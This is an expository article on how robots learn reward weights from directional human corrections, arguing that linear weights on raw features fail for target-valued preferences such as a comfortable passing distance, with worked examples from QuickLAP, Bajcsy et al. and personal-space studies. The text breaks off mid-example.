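# When directional corrections fail: reward features that people want near a target value

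## Reward features, weights and what "farther" tells a robot

Reward learning is the part of robotics and machine learning in which a robot infers what a person wants from how the person acts, instead of following a goal that an engineer fixed in advance. The person may demonstrate the task, choose between two attempts at it, push the robot's arm or speak. People can often convey something with a single comparative word, such as "farther", "slower" or "higher". Such a word is a directional correction, which is feedback that gives the direction in which some property of the robot's behaviour should change but not the amount.

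To act on "farther", the robot has to turn the word into numbers. The usual formula treats more of each property of the robot's behaviour as either always better or always worse. This works for spilled coffee, which nobody wants more of, but less well for distance, speed and height, because people often want a moderate amount of those.

### Trajectories, features and weights

*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot arm that carries a coffee mug from the top of a cabinet down to a table while a person sits nearby. If the arm tilts the mug so far that the coffee will spill, or carries it higher above the table than the person likes, the person takes hold of the arm and pushes. Conventional controllers treat the push as a disturbance, and the arm returns to its planned path as soon as the person lets go. Losey and colleagues treat the push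 as evidence that the robot has the wrong objective, and use it to change how the arm does the rest of the task.

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions a robot goes through in one run of a task. For an arm, the state might be the position and velocity of every joint, and the action the command sent to the motors at that moment. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) write a trajectory as a list of state-action pairs in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, and each simulated run in their experiments has 500 time steps.

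A reward feature reduces the trajectory's 500 pairs of numbers to one measured property that a person might care about. For a simulated arm that had to pick up a cube, Yang and colleagues used the gripper's height, its speed, its distance from a bottle, its distance from the cube and how well it lifted the cube. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a method that learns from pushes and speech together, used up to six features for a simulated car, including its speed, its offset from the lane and its distance from traffic cones.

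Each feature then gets a weight, the number that multiplies it in the reward. The sign of the weight says whether more of the feature is better or worse, and its size says how much the feature counts. Adding up the products gives a linear reward:

R(ξ) = w₁Φ₁(ξ) + w₂Φ₂(ξ) + … + wₙΦₙ(ξ)

Here ξ is the trajectory, Φ₁ to Φₙ are its features and w₁ to wₙ are their weights. The robot searches for the trajectory with the highest R and carries it out. In Losey and colleagues' set-up, the true weights exist only in the person's head. The robot works with an estimate of them, and learning means improving that estimate.

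Suppose a robot considers two features, its closest distance to a person and the length of its path, both in metres, with a weight of 2 on distance and −1 on path length. A route that passes 0.6 m from the person and is 2.0 m long has a reward of 2 × 0.6 − 2.0 = −0.8. A detour that passes at 1.0 m and is 2.5 m long has a reward of 2 × 1.0 − 2.5 = −0.5, so the robot takes the detour. If the weight on distance drops to 1, the rewards become −1.4 for the short route and −1.5 for the detour, and the robot takes the short route. Doubling both weights would change neither choice because only their proportions matter, so Abi Nader and colleagues bring weights to a common scale before they compare what the robot learned with what the person wanted.

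Losey et al. and Abi Nader et al. both compute a feature of the whole trajectory as a sum over its moments. The closest distance to a person is instead the minimum distance during the run. Both kinds of feature can be used in the linear reward.

For distance, it matters more that the reward rises at a constant rate. With a weight of 2, an extra 10 cm adds 0.2 to the reward whether the robot is 0.4 m or 2.9 m from the person. A linear reward on the raw distance therefore can't represent a person who welcomes the extra 10 cm at 0.4 m but not at 2.9 m.

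### Three shapes of preference

In a simplified version of the mug example, a robot carries a hot mug past a seated person, and its closest distance to that person, d, can be anywhere from 0.3 m to 3.0 m. The person likes 1.2 m best, because the mug feels intrusive any nearer and is awkward to watch any farther away. Everything else about the run stays the same.

On a graph of the person's liking against d, a monotone feature gives a line that only rises or only falls. For someone who is frightened of hot coffee and gains from every extra centimetre, the line is still rising at 3.0 m. The price of a given train ticket is an everyday example, because the buyer would always rather pay less.

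With a threshold feature, reward rises up to a point and then stays flat. Too little headroom in a doorway is a nuisance, for example, but once a person can walk through upright, another half metre makes no difference.

If the feature is target-valued, the line rises to a peak and then falls, so both too little and too much are worse than the value at the peak. That value is the target, or set point, and in the running example it is 1.2 m. Most people have a target for the temperature of an office or the volume of a radio. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. The matching idea in statistics is the ideal point model, in which people like an option more the closer it is to one best point. Massimino and Davenport (2018), in *As you like it*, use this model to estimate a person's tastes from choices between pairs of items. They stress that it makes preferences non-monotonic, meaning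 that too much of a feature can be as bad as too little.

In *The anisotropy of personal space*, Welsch, von Castell and Hecht (2019) measured something close to the last two shapes for distance itself. They placed 24 people at 15 distances from a stranger, from 40 cm to 250 cm, and asked them to imagine wanting directions in an unfamiliar city. Participants rated each distance on a scale from −100 (much too close) through 0 (ideal) to +100 (much too far). The preferred distance averaged about 88 cm. Comfort peaked at each person's own preferred distance and fell faster on the near side. Discomfort grew by about 1.35 points for every centimetre too close and by about 0.46 points for every centimetre too far, so standing 28 cm too close added roughly 38 points, and standing 28 cm too far added only 13.

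Each person's preferred distance is also fairly sharp. When Welsch and colleagues looked at the 24 individual curves, each person's discomfort began to rise almost at once on either side of a single distance. The average over all participants showed a comfortable range between about 85 cm and 100 cm because their preferred distances differed.

Comfort follows a different curve when a robot only passes by. In *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances* (Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues, 2022), 32 people walked down a corridor while a humanoid robot came the other way, passing them at distances from 50 cm to 130 cm. Average comfort on a seven-point scale rose from 4.12 at 50 cm to 6.65 at 110 cm, but from 90 cm onwards each further step of 10 cm made no significant difference. The averages at 120 cm and 130 cm were slightly lower than at 100 cm, again not significantly, and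 Neggers and colleagues chose a curve that levels off. Comfort therefore has a threshold shape within the measured range, but the study would have missed any decline beyond 130 cm.

The two experiments differ in what the person was there to do. Welsch and colleagues point out that being too far away is only uncomfortable for someone who has a reason to interact, such as wanting directions. A person walking past a robot has no such reason. The shape of the reward curve therefore depends on the situation as much as on the feature, and an engineer cannot settle it for every situation by listing distance as "target-valued". In an early corridor study with ten people, Pacchierotti, Christensen and Jensfelt (2006) found that participants disliked a robot that came too near but also considered a very wide swerve unnecessary. The study was small, and "unnecessary" is a milder complaint than "uncomfortable",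 but the result hints that even people walking past a robot can find it too far away.

Where a target exists, it varies from person to person. Siebert, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *The Influence of Distance and Lateral Offset of Follow Me Robots*, had a small robot follow 18 people down a hallway at about 1.2 or 2.0 m while carrying their phones. The shorter distance was preferred by 70% of those with a high affinity for technology, but 87.5% of those with a low affinity preferred the longer one. The survey of earlier work in *SensHRPS* (2025), a study of personal space around robots, reports that the preferred distance also depends on the robot's size, direction of movement and social role, and concludes that comfortable distances are hard to generalize. A factory setting of 1.2 m will therefore be wrong for many customers, who will have to correct the robot themselves.

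### What a comparative word means

Speech can name the feature a person wants changed, as in "farther from the laptop", whereas a push can change several features at once. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) gives the example of a person who drags a robot arm away from a laptop. The drag also moves the arm away from the edge of the table, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and the robot cannot determine from the drag alone which of these changes the person wanted. In a simulated arm task, Abi Nader and colleagues cut the error in the learned weights by more than half when they added speech to the pushes.

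But unlike a push, which ends at a particular point, a word such as "farther" doesn't specify how far to go. *Comparatives, Semantics of* (Kennedy, 2004) sets out an analysis in which an adjective such as "large" or "close" links a thing to a degree on a scale, and a comparative puts two degrees in order. "Titan is larger than Hyperion" is true if Titan's size exceeds Hyperion's. It doesn't imply that Titan is large or indicate how big the difference is. To convey the difference, a speaker has to add a measure, as in "half a metre farther".

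Kennedy observes in *The Sorites Paradox in Linguistics* that "tall" is vague but "taller" is not. If Kim's height exceeds Lee's by 5 mm, then Kim is taller than Lee, whether or not either of them is tall. Similarly, a directional correction such as "farther" specifies the direction of a change exactly but leaves its size open.

Kennedy writes about statements, but the analysis extends easily to requests, such as corrections. When the cup passes at 0.6 m and the person says "farther", the person is asking for a value of d greater than 0.6 m. A pass at 0.61 m would satisfy the literal request, and so would a pass at 3.0 m, although the person wants 1.2 m. The meaning of "farther" doesn't imply that 3.0 m is better than 1.2 m, or even that it is better than 0.6 m.

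A robot can learn a little more from other phrasings. In Kennedy's account, "too" and "enough" relate a degree to a standard. "Too close" therefore means that 0.6 m is less than some required distance, and "far enough" means that the current distance meets the requirement, but neither phrase specifies what the required distance is.

The comparison also depends on where the robot is. If the cup passes at 2.4 m on the next run, the same person will say "closer". Their preference for 1.2 m hasn't changed, although the two remarks might suggest that it has. The table compares this person with two others, one who always wants more distance and one who stops caring beyond 0.9 m, roughly where comfort levelled off in the study by Neggers and colleagues.

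| Closest distance now | Always wants more | Stops caring beyond 0.9 m | Likes 1.2 m best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m | "farther" | "farther" | "farther" |
| 1.2 m | "farther" | no correction | no correction |
| 2.4 m | "farther" | no correction | "closer" |

At 0.6 m, all three people say "farther." A robot that receives only this one correction cannot tell them apart, so its next action depends on what it assumes "farther" means.

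A comparative can describe a difference without expressing a preference. To train their system, Yang and colleagues paired trajectories and labelled each pair with a phrase for how the second differed from the first. They note that "move faster" can be the right label for a pair even when users want the robot to move slowly. The phrase expresses a preference only when a person watches a run and chooses to say it, and methods differ in what they infer from that choice.

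On hearing "farther", the robot could raise the weight on d, much as Losey and colleagues raise the weight of any feature that a push has increased. This works for a monotone feature but can go badly wrong for one with a target. The robot could instead use the word to bound the target, so that "farther" at 0.6 m means the best distance is above 0.6 m, and "closer" at 2.4 m means it is below 2.4 m. The most cautious reading is a local comparison, in which "farther" means only that a run that passed somewhat farther away would be better than this one. Yang and colleagues interpret "move farther from the stove" this way. Under this reading, the value of runs much farther out remains open.

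## Treating a correction as a change of weight

Much of the research on learning from corrections relies on changing weights. The approach has real strengths, and any alternative has to match them.

### The case for learning weights

A linear reward with six features has only six unknown numbers, so one correction can give useful information about several of them. Learning how much a person likes each value of every feature would require data from many more distances, speeds and heights. Weights are also easy to inspect. An engineer who reads a weight of 40 on distance from traffic cones and 5 on speed can see why a car slows down to keep clear of a cone.

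A learned weight also applies beyond the moment of the correction. Losey and colleagues give this as their reason for learning a reward instead of storing the corrected path. If a person has pushed the arm closer to one table, the arm will also move closer to a second table later in the task. A stored path would give the arm no guidance at the second table.

People can also teach weights quickly. In *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*, Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020) asked 17 volunteers to teach a simulated robot arm to reach past an obstacle and a simulated quadrotor to fly through a gate. The volunteers pressed keys while the robot moved, and the robot used only the direction of each key press. It kept a region of possible weights and, after each correction, discarded those under which a small change in that direction would have made the current motion worse. If the robot always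 acts on a weight vector near the middle of the region, each correction is guaranteed to remove at least a certain proportion of the region's volume, which is a fifth for the arm's five weights. The volunteers succeeded in 98% of rounds with the arm and 94% with the quadrotor, and successful rounds took an average of 3.7 and 3.3 corrections, respectively.

The reward in both games included each joint angle or position and its square, so suitable weights could put the best value in the middle of the range. The study therefore shows how few corrections people need to teach a set of weights, but not that weights on the raw angles and positions alone would have been enough.

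### Adding the feature difference

The simplest rule for changing a weight predates these games. In 2017, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, derived it for a robot arm that a person pushes during a task. A push acts at one moment, so the robot first spreads it smoothly along the planned trajectory, ξ_R, to estimate the trajectory the person had in mind, ξ_H. It then computes the features of both trajectories and adds the difference to its weights:

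new w = old w + α [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

The learning rate α is positive and sets the step size. Suppose the robot planned to pass the seated person at 0.6 m, the push implies a pass at 0.8 m, and α is 0.5. The weight on distance then rises by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Bajcsy and colleagues also use distance as an example, where the weight on distance goes up when the corrected trajectory stays farther from the person than the planned one.

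They derive the rule from a model of how people give corrections. The model treats a corrected trajectory as exponentially more probable the higher its reward under the person's true weights, minus a penalty for the effort of pushing. The robot also starts with a Gaussian prior, a bell-shaped distribution of belief, centred on its initial weights. After some approximations, the logarithm of the probability of a weight w, given one correction that changed the feature by ΔΦ, is

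w ΔΦ − (w − old w)² / 2α

plus a constant. Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives w = old w + α ΔΦ, which is the update above.

The term w ΔΦ depends on the change in the feature, not on its starting value. A push from 0.6 m to 0.8 m therefore alters the weight as much as a push from 2.6 m to 2.8 m. This suits a monotone feature but not one that people want near a target value.

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the update with ten people, all with technical backgrounds, who corrected a real seven-jointed arm as it carried a cup. The three separate tasks were to keep the cup upright, carry it closer to the table and keep it away from a laptop. Participants used less force and spent less time pushing when the arm learned from their corrections than when it returned to its original path after each push. On seven-point scales, they rated the learning arm 5.1 for how well it understood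 them and 4.8 for collaboration, compared with 1.7 and 1.8 for the arm that did not learn. They did not find the learning arm more predictable.

The researchers chose the goal of each task themselves and showed participants the desired path beforehand. They scored the arm by how far the relevant feature ended from its value on that path, so overshooting counted against the arm as much as falling short. The learning arm scored significantly better. A linear reward can therefore bring a feature close to a chosen value, at least when the surroundings stay the same.

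Jin and colleagues compared their method with this additive update in the two games, using the length of each key press as the size of the push. The additive update needed 11.2 corrections in a successful arm round and 12.2 in a successful quadrotor round, about three to four times as many as their method. Both methods learn weights, so the result is evidence against the additive rule but not against learning weights in general.

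### Adding speech to the push

The additive update alters the weight of every feature that a push changes. QuickLAP (Abi Nader et al., Robotics: Science and Systems, 2026) uses speech to infer which of those changes the person intended. Suppose a simulated car passes too close to a traffic cone, and the driver steers away and says, "Stay away from the cones." The steering raises the cone-distance feature by 0.2, but it also moves the car off the centre of its lane, which lowers the lane-alignment feature by 0.1.

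QuickLAP first sends the driver's words to a language model, along with the feature changes, the current weights and a description of the scene. Abi Nader and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model returns an attention mask, which has a 1 for each feature the words concern and a 0 for the rest. Here cone distance gets a 1 and lane alignment a 0. The mask controls how freely each weight can move by setting its prior variance, a measure of how uncertain the robot is about the weight before the correction. This variance is about 1 for a feature with a 1 and about one millionth for a feature with a 0. The weight on lane alignment therefore hardly changes, although the steering did affect the lane position.

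A further query to the language model returns two numbers for each feature. The shift, μ, is how much the weight should change according to the words. The confidence, m, runs from 0 to 1 and is high for a specific phrase such as "Stay away from the cones" and low for a vague one such as "Stay away!" QuickLAP converts the confidence into a variance for the language:

σ² = k² (1 − m)² / (ε + m)²

Here k is a scale factor and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. As m approaches 1, the variance falls to zero, so the robot relies on the words. As m approaches 0, the variance becomes very large, so the words lose their influence.

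The last step combines the push and the words:

new w = old w + (σ² ΔΦ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1)

Λ is 1 divided by the prior variance, so it is about 1 for the cone and about a million for the lane. The table shows the change in the cone's weight when ΔΦ is 0.2, μ is 1.0, and both k and Λ are 1.

| Confidence in the words, m | Variance of the language, σ² | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81 | 0.21 |
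| 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.012 | 0.99 |

When confidence in the words is low, the weight changes by about 0.2, as it would under the additive update with α = 1. When confidence is high, the weight changes by nearly the full 1.0 that the language model proposed, although QuickLAP also caps the shift in proportion to the effect of the push. Each correction needs two calls to a language model and one line of arithmetic per feature. In the studies with people, each call took 0.4 to 1.5 seconds, and recording and transcribing the speech took additional time.

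### How well QuickLAP learned

Abi Nader and colleagues scored QuickLAP by the error in its learned weights, where 0 is a perfect match. In the simulated arm task, adding speech to the pushes cut the error from 0.102 to 0.044. The next table gives the errors on four simulated roads after four corrections, averaged over six spoken phrases. The middle column shows results for a reduced version that uses the mask but not the shift.

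| Simulated road | Steering alone | Steering and mask | QuickLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, one cone | 0.692 | 0.478 | 0.207 |
| Two lanes, cone and puddle | 0.594 | 0.303 | 0.076 |
| Three lanes, cone, puddle and car | 0.450 | 0.418 | 0.347 |
| Four lanes, several of each | 0.319 | 0.288 | 0.206 |

Abi Nader and colleagues report that QuickLAP reduced the error by more than 70%. That holds for the two simplest roads, where the error was 70% and 87% lower than with steering alone, but on the three-lane and four-lane roads it was 23% and 35% lower. QuickLAP did learn fast, since its average error across the roads was lower after one correction than that of either alternative after four.

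In these simulations, the method learned mostly from the words. A version that updated the weights from language alone, but still showed the language model what the steering had changed, did about as well as the full method (0.202 against 0.206 on the four-lane road). Without that physical context, the language model could no longer identify what vague phrases referred to, and the errors rose.

The phrases in the experiment ranged from "Be careful" and "Watch out for that thing" to "Avoid the obstacle" and "Steer clear of the cone". All except "Be careful", a general warning, were requests to keep away from something. The simulated driver intervened when the car came too close to a cone, and every true weight in the driving experiments was positive. No phrase meant that the car had moved too far away, so the simulations do not test a preference for a middle distance. QuickLAP does have a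 preferred speed, but the engineers built it into the feature, which measures closeness to a given target speed.

The measure of success also assumes that the reward is linear. If a person wants the mug to pass at 1.2 m, there is no true weight on raw distance to compare the learned weight with.

In a pilot study, 12 expert users steered a simulated arm with a SpaceMouse, a 3D hand controller, and explained their corrections aloud. Both QuickLAP and its language-only version ended with lower error than learning from the pushes alone. In the main study, 15 non-experts corrected a simulated car with a steering wheel and pedals. QuickLAP had significantly lower error than both the language-only version and learning from steering alone, and participants ranked it above both. They also found it more understandable and collaborative than steering alone, but not significantly easier to use or more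 predictable.

The difference between the full method and the language-only version appeared with the non-experts because they spoke less precisely than the simulated driver. Some said things like "move to the right lane", which matches none of the car's features. QuickLAP could use the steering when the words were unclear. It could also use the words when the steering was wrong, as when one person told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while steering towards it by mistake. This is good evidence for combining the two kinds of feedback.

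The QuickLAP studies are weaker evidence about what people want, because participants first watched the behaviour they were supposed to teach, as in the earlier study by Bajcsy and colleagues. Nobody in either study chose a comfortable distance and then tried to teach it. Abi Nader and colleagues list as a limitation that they assumed a single best behaviour for everyone to imitate, which suits driving better than social navigation, where goals are more personal.

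### When "farther" is followed by "closer"

Suppose the robot with the mug has a reward of w × d. If w is positive, every extra centimetre adds reward, so the robot passes at 3.0 m, the far end of its range. If w is negative, it passes at 0.3 m, the near end. If w is zero, all distances are equally good, so the robot has no reason to choose the person's preferred 1.2 m.

The size of the weight makes no difference here, because weights of 0.01 and 100 both send the robot to 3.0 m. Replacing d with its square root or logarithm wouldn't help either. Both rise with distance, so the best value remains at one end of the range.

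With the additive update and a learning rate of 1, the robot swings from one end to the other:

- The weight starts at 0 and the robot happens to pass at 0.6 m. The person pushes it out to 0.8 m, the weight rises to 0.2, and the next pass is at 3.0 m.
- The person pushes it back to 2.5 m. The weight falls by 0.5 to −0.3, and the robot passes at 0.3 m.
- The person pushes it out to 0.7 m. The weight rises by 0.4 to 0.1, and the robot is back at 3.0 m.

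A smaller learning rate would shrink all three weights by the same factor without changing their signs, so the robot would make the same swings. Speech doesn't solve the problem either. A better language model could give QuickLAP a more accurate mask and shift, but QuickLAP would still have to express the result as a weight on distance, and no weight on d alone makes 1.2 m the best distance.

The same conflict appears if the robot treats the words as constraints. "Farther" at 0.6 m means a slightly larger d would have a higher reward, which requires w > 0. "Closer" at 2.4 m requires w < 0. No weight satisfies both, although the person wanted 1.2 m the whole time.

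The robot's next action depends on how it represents its uncertainty. *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* (Losey and O'Malley, 2018) rewrites the additive update as a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. The filter keeps a best estimate of the weights and tracks how uncertain that estimate is. In the paper's simulations with two features, a robot using the filter learned faster than one using the plain update.

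To see how such a filter handles the mug, suppose the robot starts with a Gaussian belief about w, with mean 0 and variance 1. It treats "farther" as a measurement of +1 and "closer" as −1, each with a noise variance of 1. The robot combines Gaussian information by adding the precisions, where a precision is 1 divided by a variance, and averaging the values weighted by precision.

After "farther", the total precision is 1 + 1 = 2, so the mean is 1/2 and the variance is 1/2. "Closer" raises the total precision to 3, so the mean becomes (0 + 1 − 1)/3 = 0 and the variance falls to 1/3. The robot's belief is now more concentrated around a weight of zero than it was at the start, which amounts to believing that distance does not matter, even though both of the person's corrections were about distance.

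More corrections make the robot more confident in the wrong conclusion. After ten pairs of "farther" and "closer", the mean is still 0 and the variance is 1/21, or about 0.05. Two measurements of 0 would have produced the same belief as the first pair, so the robot can't distinguish a person who cares a lot about distance from one who doesn't care at all.

The variance falls because, in this calculation, it depends on the number of measurements and their noise but not on their values. Losey and O'Malley use a similar property in their filter. The robot can compute its next uncertainty before the person gives the correction, so it can choose situations that will teach it the most. They also let the weights drift a little between corrections, which would keep the variance from reaching zero but would not make it rise when two corrections conflict.

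The false confidence then affects the robot's later decisions. Losey and O'Malley propose that a robot should seek corrections about the features it is least sure of and, once the person has stopped correcting it, plan cautiously around any that remain uncertain. A robot confident that distance has zero weight would do neither for distance. QuickLAP avoids this problem because it keeps no running variance and starts each correction with a fresh prior around the current weight. But an equal and opposite pair of corrections still returns the weight to where it began.

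A method that discards impossible weights would at least reveal the conflict. The correction "farther" leaves only positive weights, and a later "closer" leaves none. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a formal check. The robot learns the weights in a safety constraint, which is a limit on allowed motions, instead of the weights in a reward. The method either succeeds within a known maximum number of corrections or reports that no weights in the permitted range fit. In tests with two simulation games and a real arm that poured water, people taught the constraint with tens of corrections.

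The drawback of a strict rule is that if a person says "closer" by accident, it discards the correct weight, whereas a Gaussian learner averages the mistake out. Jin and colleagues soften their rule by letting the robot average several corrections before it discards anything. Averaging is the right way to handle accidental corrections, but "farther" at 0.6 m and "closer" at 2.4 m are both accurate, and averaging them destroys the information in them.

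### Middle values from a trade-off

Defenders of weights can fairly object that no real robot's reward is only w × d. The reward also penalizes time, energy use and path length, and these penalties can keep the robot from the far end of the range.

Suppose the direct path passes the person at 0.6 m and the robot pays a detour cost of (d − 0.6)² for leaving it. A squared cost is realistic for small detours. If the robot has to cover 2 m and swings out by x metres at the halfway point, the extra length is 2√(1 + x²) − 2 metres, which is close to x². For x = 0.6, the extra length is 0.33 m and x² is 0.36. The reward is now

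R = w d − (d − 0.6)²

The slope of this curve is w − 2(d − 0.6). Setting it to zero gives the best distance:

d = 0.6 + w/2

A weight of 1.2 therefore makes the robot pass at 1.2 m, the distance the person wants. Every extra centimetre still adds reward for distance, but beyond 1.2 m the longer detour subtracts more reward than the distance adds. A similar balance could explain how the arm in the study by Bajcsy and colleagues came close to the desired path, since its reward also included a feature for velocity.

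Corrections no longer have to conflict if the robot judges them against the whole reward, as Jin and colleagues do. "Farther" at 0.9 m means the slope there is positive, so w must be greater than 0.6. "Closer" at 1.5 m means w must be less than 1.8, and "closer" at 1.3 m lowers that limit to 1.4. Together, the three corrections confine w to values between 0.6 and 1.4, which correspond to distances between 0.9 m and 1.3 m, so the robot is closing in on 1.2 m with a single weight.

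The additive update also works here if its steps are a suitable size. With a learning rate of 3, a push from 0.6 m to 0.8 m raises the weight from 0 to 0.6, and the robot passes at 0.9 m. Another push of 20 cm raises the weight to 1.2, and the robot passes at 1.2 m, so the person has nothing left to correct.

### The same weight in another room

A learned reward was attractive mainly because it would carry over to new situations, such as the second table. That example works if the person wants the arm as close to each table as the rest of the task allows. If the person wants the arm near a target distance instead, the weight of 1.2 is right only in the situation where the robot learned it.

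In another room, the direct path passes the same person at 2.0 m. The reward is 1.2d − (d − 2.0)², which is highest at d = 2.0 + 1.2/2 = 2.6 m. The robot therefore detours to pass another 0.6 m away, even though the direct path was already 0.8 m farther from the person than they like.

In general, if the direct path passes at distance d₀ and the detour penalty is c(d − d₀)², a weight of w makes the best distance d₀ + w/(2c). The weight therefore sets how far the robot moves away from its direct path, but the person cares about the resulting distance. The table applies the learned weight to several situations and gives the weight each would require.

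| Direct path passes at | Detour cost | Distance with w = 1.2 | Weight needed for 1.2 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m | (d − 0.6)² | 1.2 m | 1.2 |
| 0.6 m | 2(d − 0.6)² | 0.9 m | 2.4 |
| 1.2 m | (d − 1.2)² | 1.8 m | 0 |
| 2.0 m | (d − 2.0)² | 2.6 m | −1.6 |

In the second row, the room is the same but the penalty for detours is twice as large, perhaps because the battery is low, and the robot comes 30 cm too close. In the third row, the direct path is already perfect, but the robot leaves it.

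Further corrections can't fix this while both rooms share one weight. If the person teaches the robot to pass at 1.2 m in the room with the 2.0 m path, the weight becomes −1.6. In the original room, the formula then gives 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 m, so the robot passes as close as it can, at 0.3 m. The sign contradiction also returns, because "farther" on the direct path in the original room requires a positive weight, while "closer" on the direct path in the other room requires a negative one. The weight with the smallest total squared error is −0.2, which makes the robot pass at 0.5 m in the original room and 1.9 m in the other. Both distances miss the target by 70 cm and are only 10 cm from the direct paths the robot would have taken with no learning.

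Someone who is frightened of hot coffee, and for whom another metre of distance is always worth the same detour, would want the robot to use its extra room to stay 2.6 m away. A weight of 1.2 describes that person's preference, but for someone with a target distance it also reflects the layout of one particular room.

An engineer could keep the trade-off and store a separate weight for every room. A robot that worked in 20 rooms would then need 20 weights to represent a single preference for 1.2 m, and people would have to correct it in each room. This would give up the small number of parameters and the quick learning that made weights attractive. Bajcsy and colleagues aimed only to improve the task in progress, and left open when and how a robot should apply what it has learned to new tasks. If a robot always takes the same route past the same chair, and its detours always carry the same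 penalty, a weight of 1.2 is a good way to store the person's preference.

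## Reshaping the feature so that a weight is enough

Engineers who use linear rewards usually account for people wanting some things in moderation before the robot learns anything. They do this by reparameterization, which means replacing a raw feature with a function of it. For example, they replace the raw distance d with a function of d that is highest at the distance people prefer. More of this new feature is always better, so one positive weight can express the preference.

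Reshaping the features changes only the curve that each weight multiplies. The reward is still a weighted sum of features, so the learning rules from the previous section work as before.

### Bowls, caps and bands

Three formulas cover most of the features that designers use:

- Bowl around a target T: φ = 1 − ((d − T) / T)²
- Distance that saturates at r: φ = min(d / r, 1)
- Hard band from a to b: φ = 1 if a ≤ d ≤ b, and 0 otherwise

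The table gives their values for the robot with the mug. The target is 1.2 m, the distance saturates at 0.9 m, and the band runs from 0.9 m to 1.5 m.

| Closest distance | Bowl | Saturating distance | Hard band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.6 m | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.9 m | 0.94 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.2 m | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 m | 0.94 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.4 m | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3.0 m | −1.25 | 1 | 0 |

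With the feature shaped like an upside-down bowl, the two corrections that used to cancel now change it in the same direction. A push from 0.6 m out to 0.8 m raises the feature from 0.75 to 0.89, and a push from 2.4 m in to 2.2 m raises it from 0 to 0.31. The additive update therefore increases the weight both times, and the robot learns that distance matters.

The saturating distance changes with the first push but not the second, since it equals 1 at both 2.4 m and 2.2 m. That suits a person who stops caring beyond 0.9 m, but that person would never have said "closer". The hard band's value doesn't change with either push, because both start and end outside the band. It also gives a planner no slope to follow towards the acceptable range, which is a good reason to prefer a curve with sloping sides.

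A weight on the bowl works much better across rooms than a weight on raw distance. With a weight of 13 on the bowl and the same detour penalty as before (the squared distance from the direct path), the robot passes the person at 1.14 m when the direct path passes at 0.6 m, and at 1.28 m when the direct path passes at 2.0 m. In the same two rooms, the weight of 1.2 on raw distance gave 1.2 m and 2.6 m. The direct path still affects the robot's distance from the person, but a larger weight on the bowl would reduce this effect.

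Industrial engineers have used such curves for decades. *Multiple responses*, a page in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's statistics handbook, gives formulas that Derringer and Suich published in 1980 for tuning manufacturing processes. The formulas convert a measured property into a score from 0 to 1. There is one for properties to maximize, one for properties to minimize and one for cases where "target is best". In the handbook's example, a tyre compound should have a hardness between 60 and 75, ideally 67.5. The recommended recipe has a predicted hardness of 69.26, which scores 0.76.

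In the target version, the engineer chooses a lower limit, a target and an upper limit, so the score can fall at different rates on the two sides. Suppose the limits are 0.3 m and 3.0 m, the target is 1.2 m, and the score falls linearly from 1 at the target to 0 at each limit. Passing 60 cm too close then scores 0.33, and passing 60 cm too far away scores 0.67. This is closer than a symmetric bowl to what Welsch and colleagues measured, because discomfort in their study grew about three times as fast on the near side.

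The handbook's method takes the geometric mean of the scores, so a zero on one property makes the overall score zero and the product unacceptable. A linear reward adds the scores, so a robot can make up for a bad distance with a short path.

### Targets that engineers build in

Abi Nader and colleagues reshaped all six of QuickLAP's driving features. They scaled each one to have a maximum of 1 and to fall to about 0 in undesirable situations. The speed feature is a bowl:

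speed desirability = 1 − ((v − v_target) / v_target)²

With a target of 50 km/h, the feature is 0.96 at both 40 and 60 km/h, and 0.75 at 25 km/h. The lane alignment feature also peaks at its target, the centre of the lane, and falls on either side. The off-road feature equals 1 anywhere on the road and falls with the square of the distance beyond the edge.

For traffic cones, the feature is 1 minus a penalty proportional to (r_safe − d) / r_safe, where d is the car's distance from the cone and r_safe is a safe radius around it. The penalty also shrinks as the horizontal distance between the car and the cone grows. It reaches zero at the safe radius, and since the feature cannot exceed 1, moving farther away does not increase it. The features for other cars and puddles work the same way.

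The instructions for QuickLAP's language model depend on this design. Abi Nader and colleagues tell the model that the reward is the sum of the features, and ask it to change each weight by an amount between 0 and 6. A range without negative numbers makes sense if more of every feature is good, although they also ask for a direction later in the instructions.

Autonomous driving researchers built targets into features well before they used language models. In *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020) learned a linear reward from recordings of drivers at American roundabouts. For their speed feature, they squared the difference between the car's speed and a desired speed, set to the speed limit, at each moment and then averaged the results. Without the square, a car that spent half its time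 at 20 km/h and half at 80 km/h would count as a perfect match for 50 km/h.

For the distance to another car, they used e^(−d), where d is the distance in metres. This falls from 0.37 at 1 m to 0.007 at 5 m, so like a saturating distance, it barely changes once the cars are far apart, but it levels off smoothly.

The built-in knowledge made predictions much more accurate. When cars drove without interacting, the learned reward predicted paths that were on average 0.21 m from the real ones, compared with 3.73 m for a neural network that learned its own features. On roads that neither method had seen in training, the errors were 0.74 m and 46.70 m. Wu and colleagues suggest that their training set of 80 drives of this kind was too small for the network. A robot that learns from a handful of corrections has even less data, so the result supports using hand-built features there too.

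But the speed limit is a rule and doesn't measure the speed each driver likes. Wu and colleagues fitted one reward to everyone in the data and describe it as an average.

### When the built-in target is wrong

Suppose QuickLAP's speed feature has a target of 50 km/h, but the driver prefers 40 km/h. On an empty road the car settles at 50. The driver says "slower" and brakes to 45.

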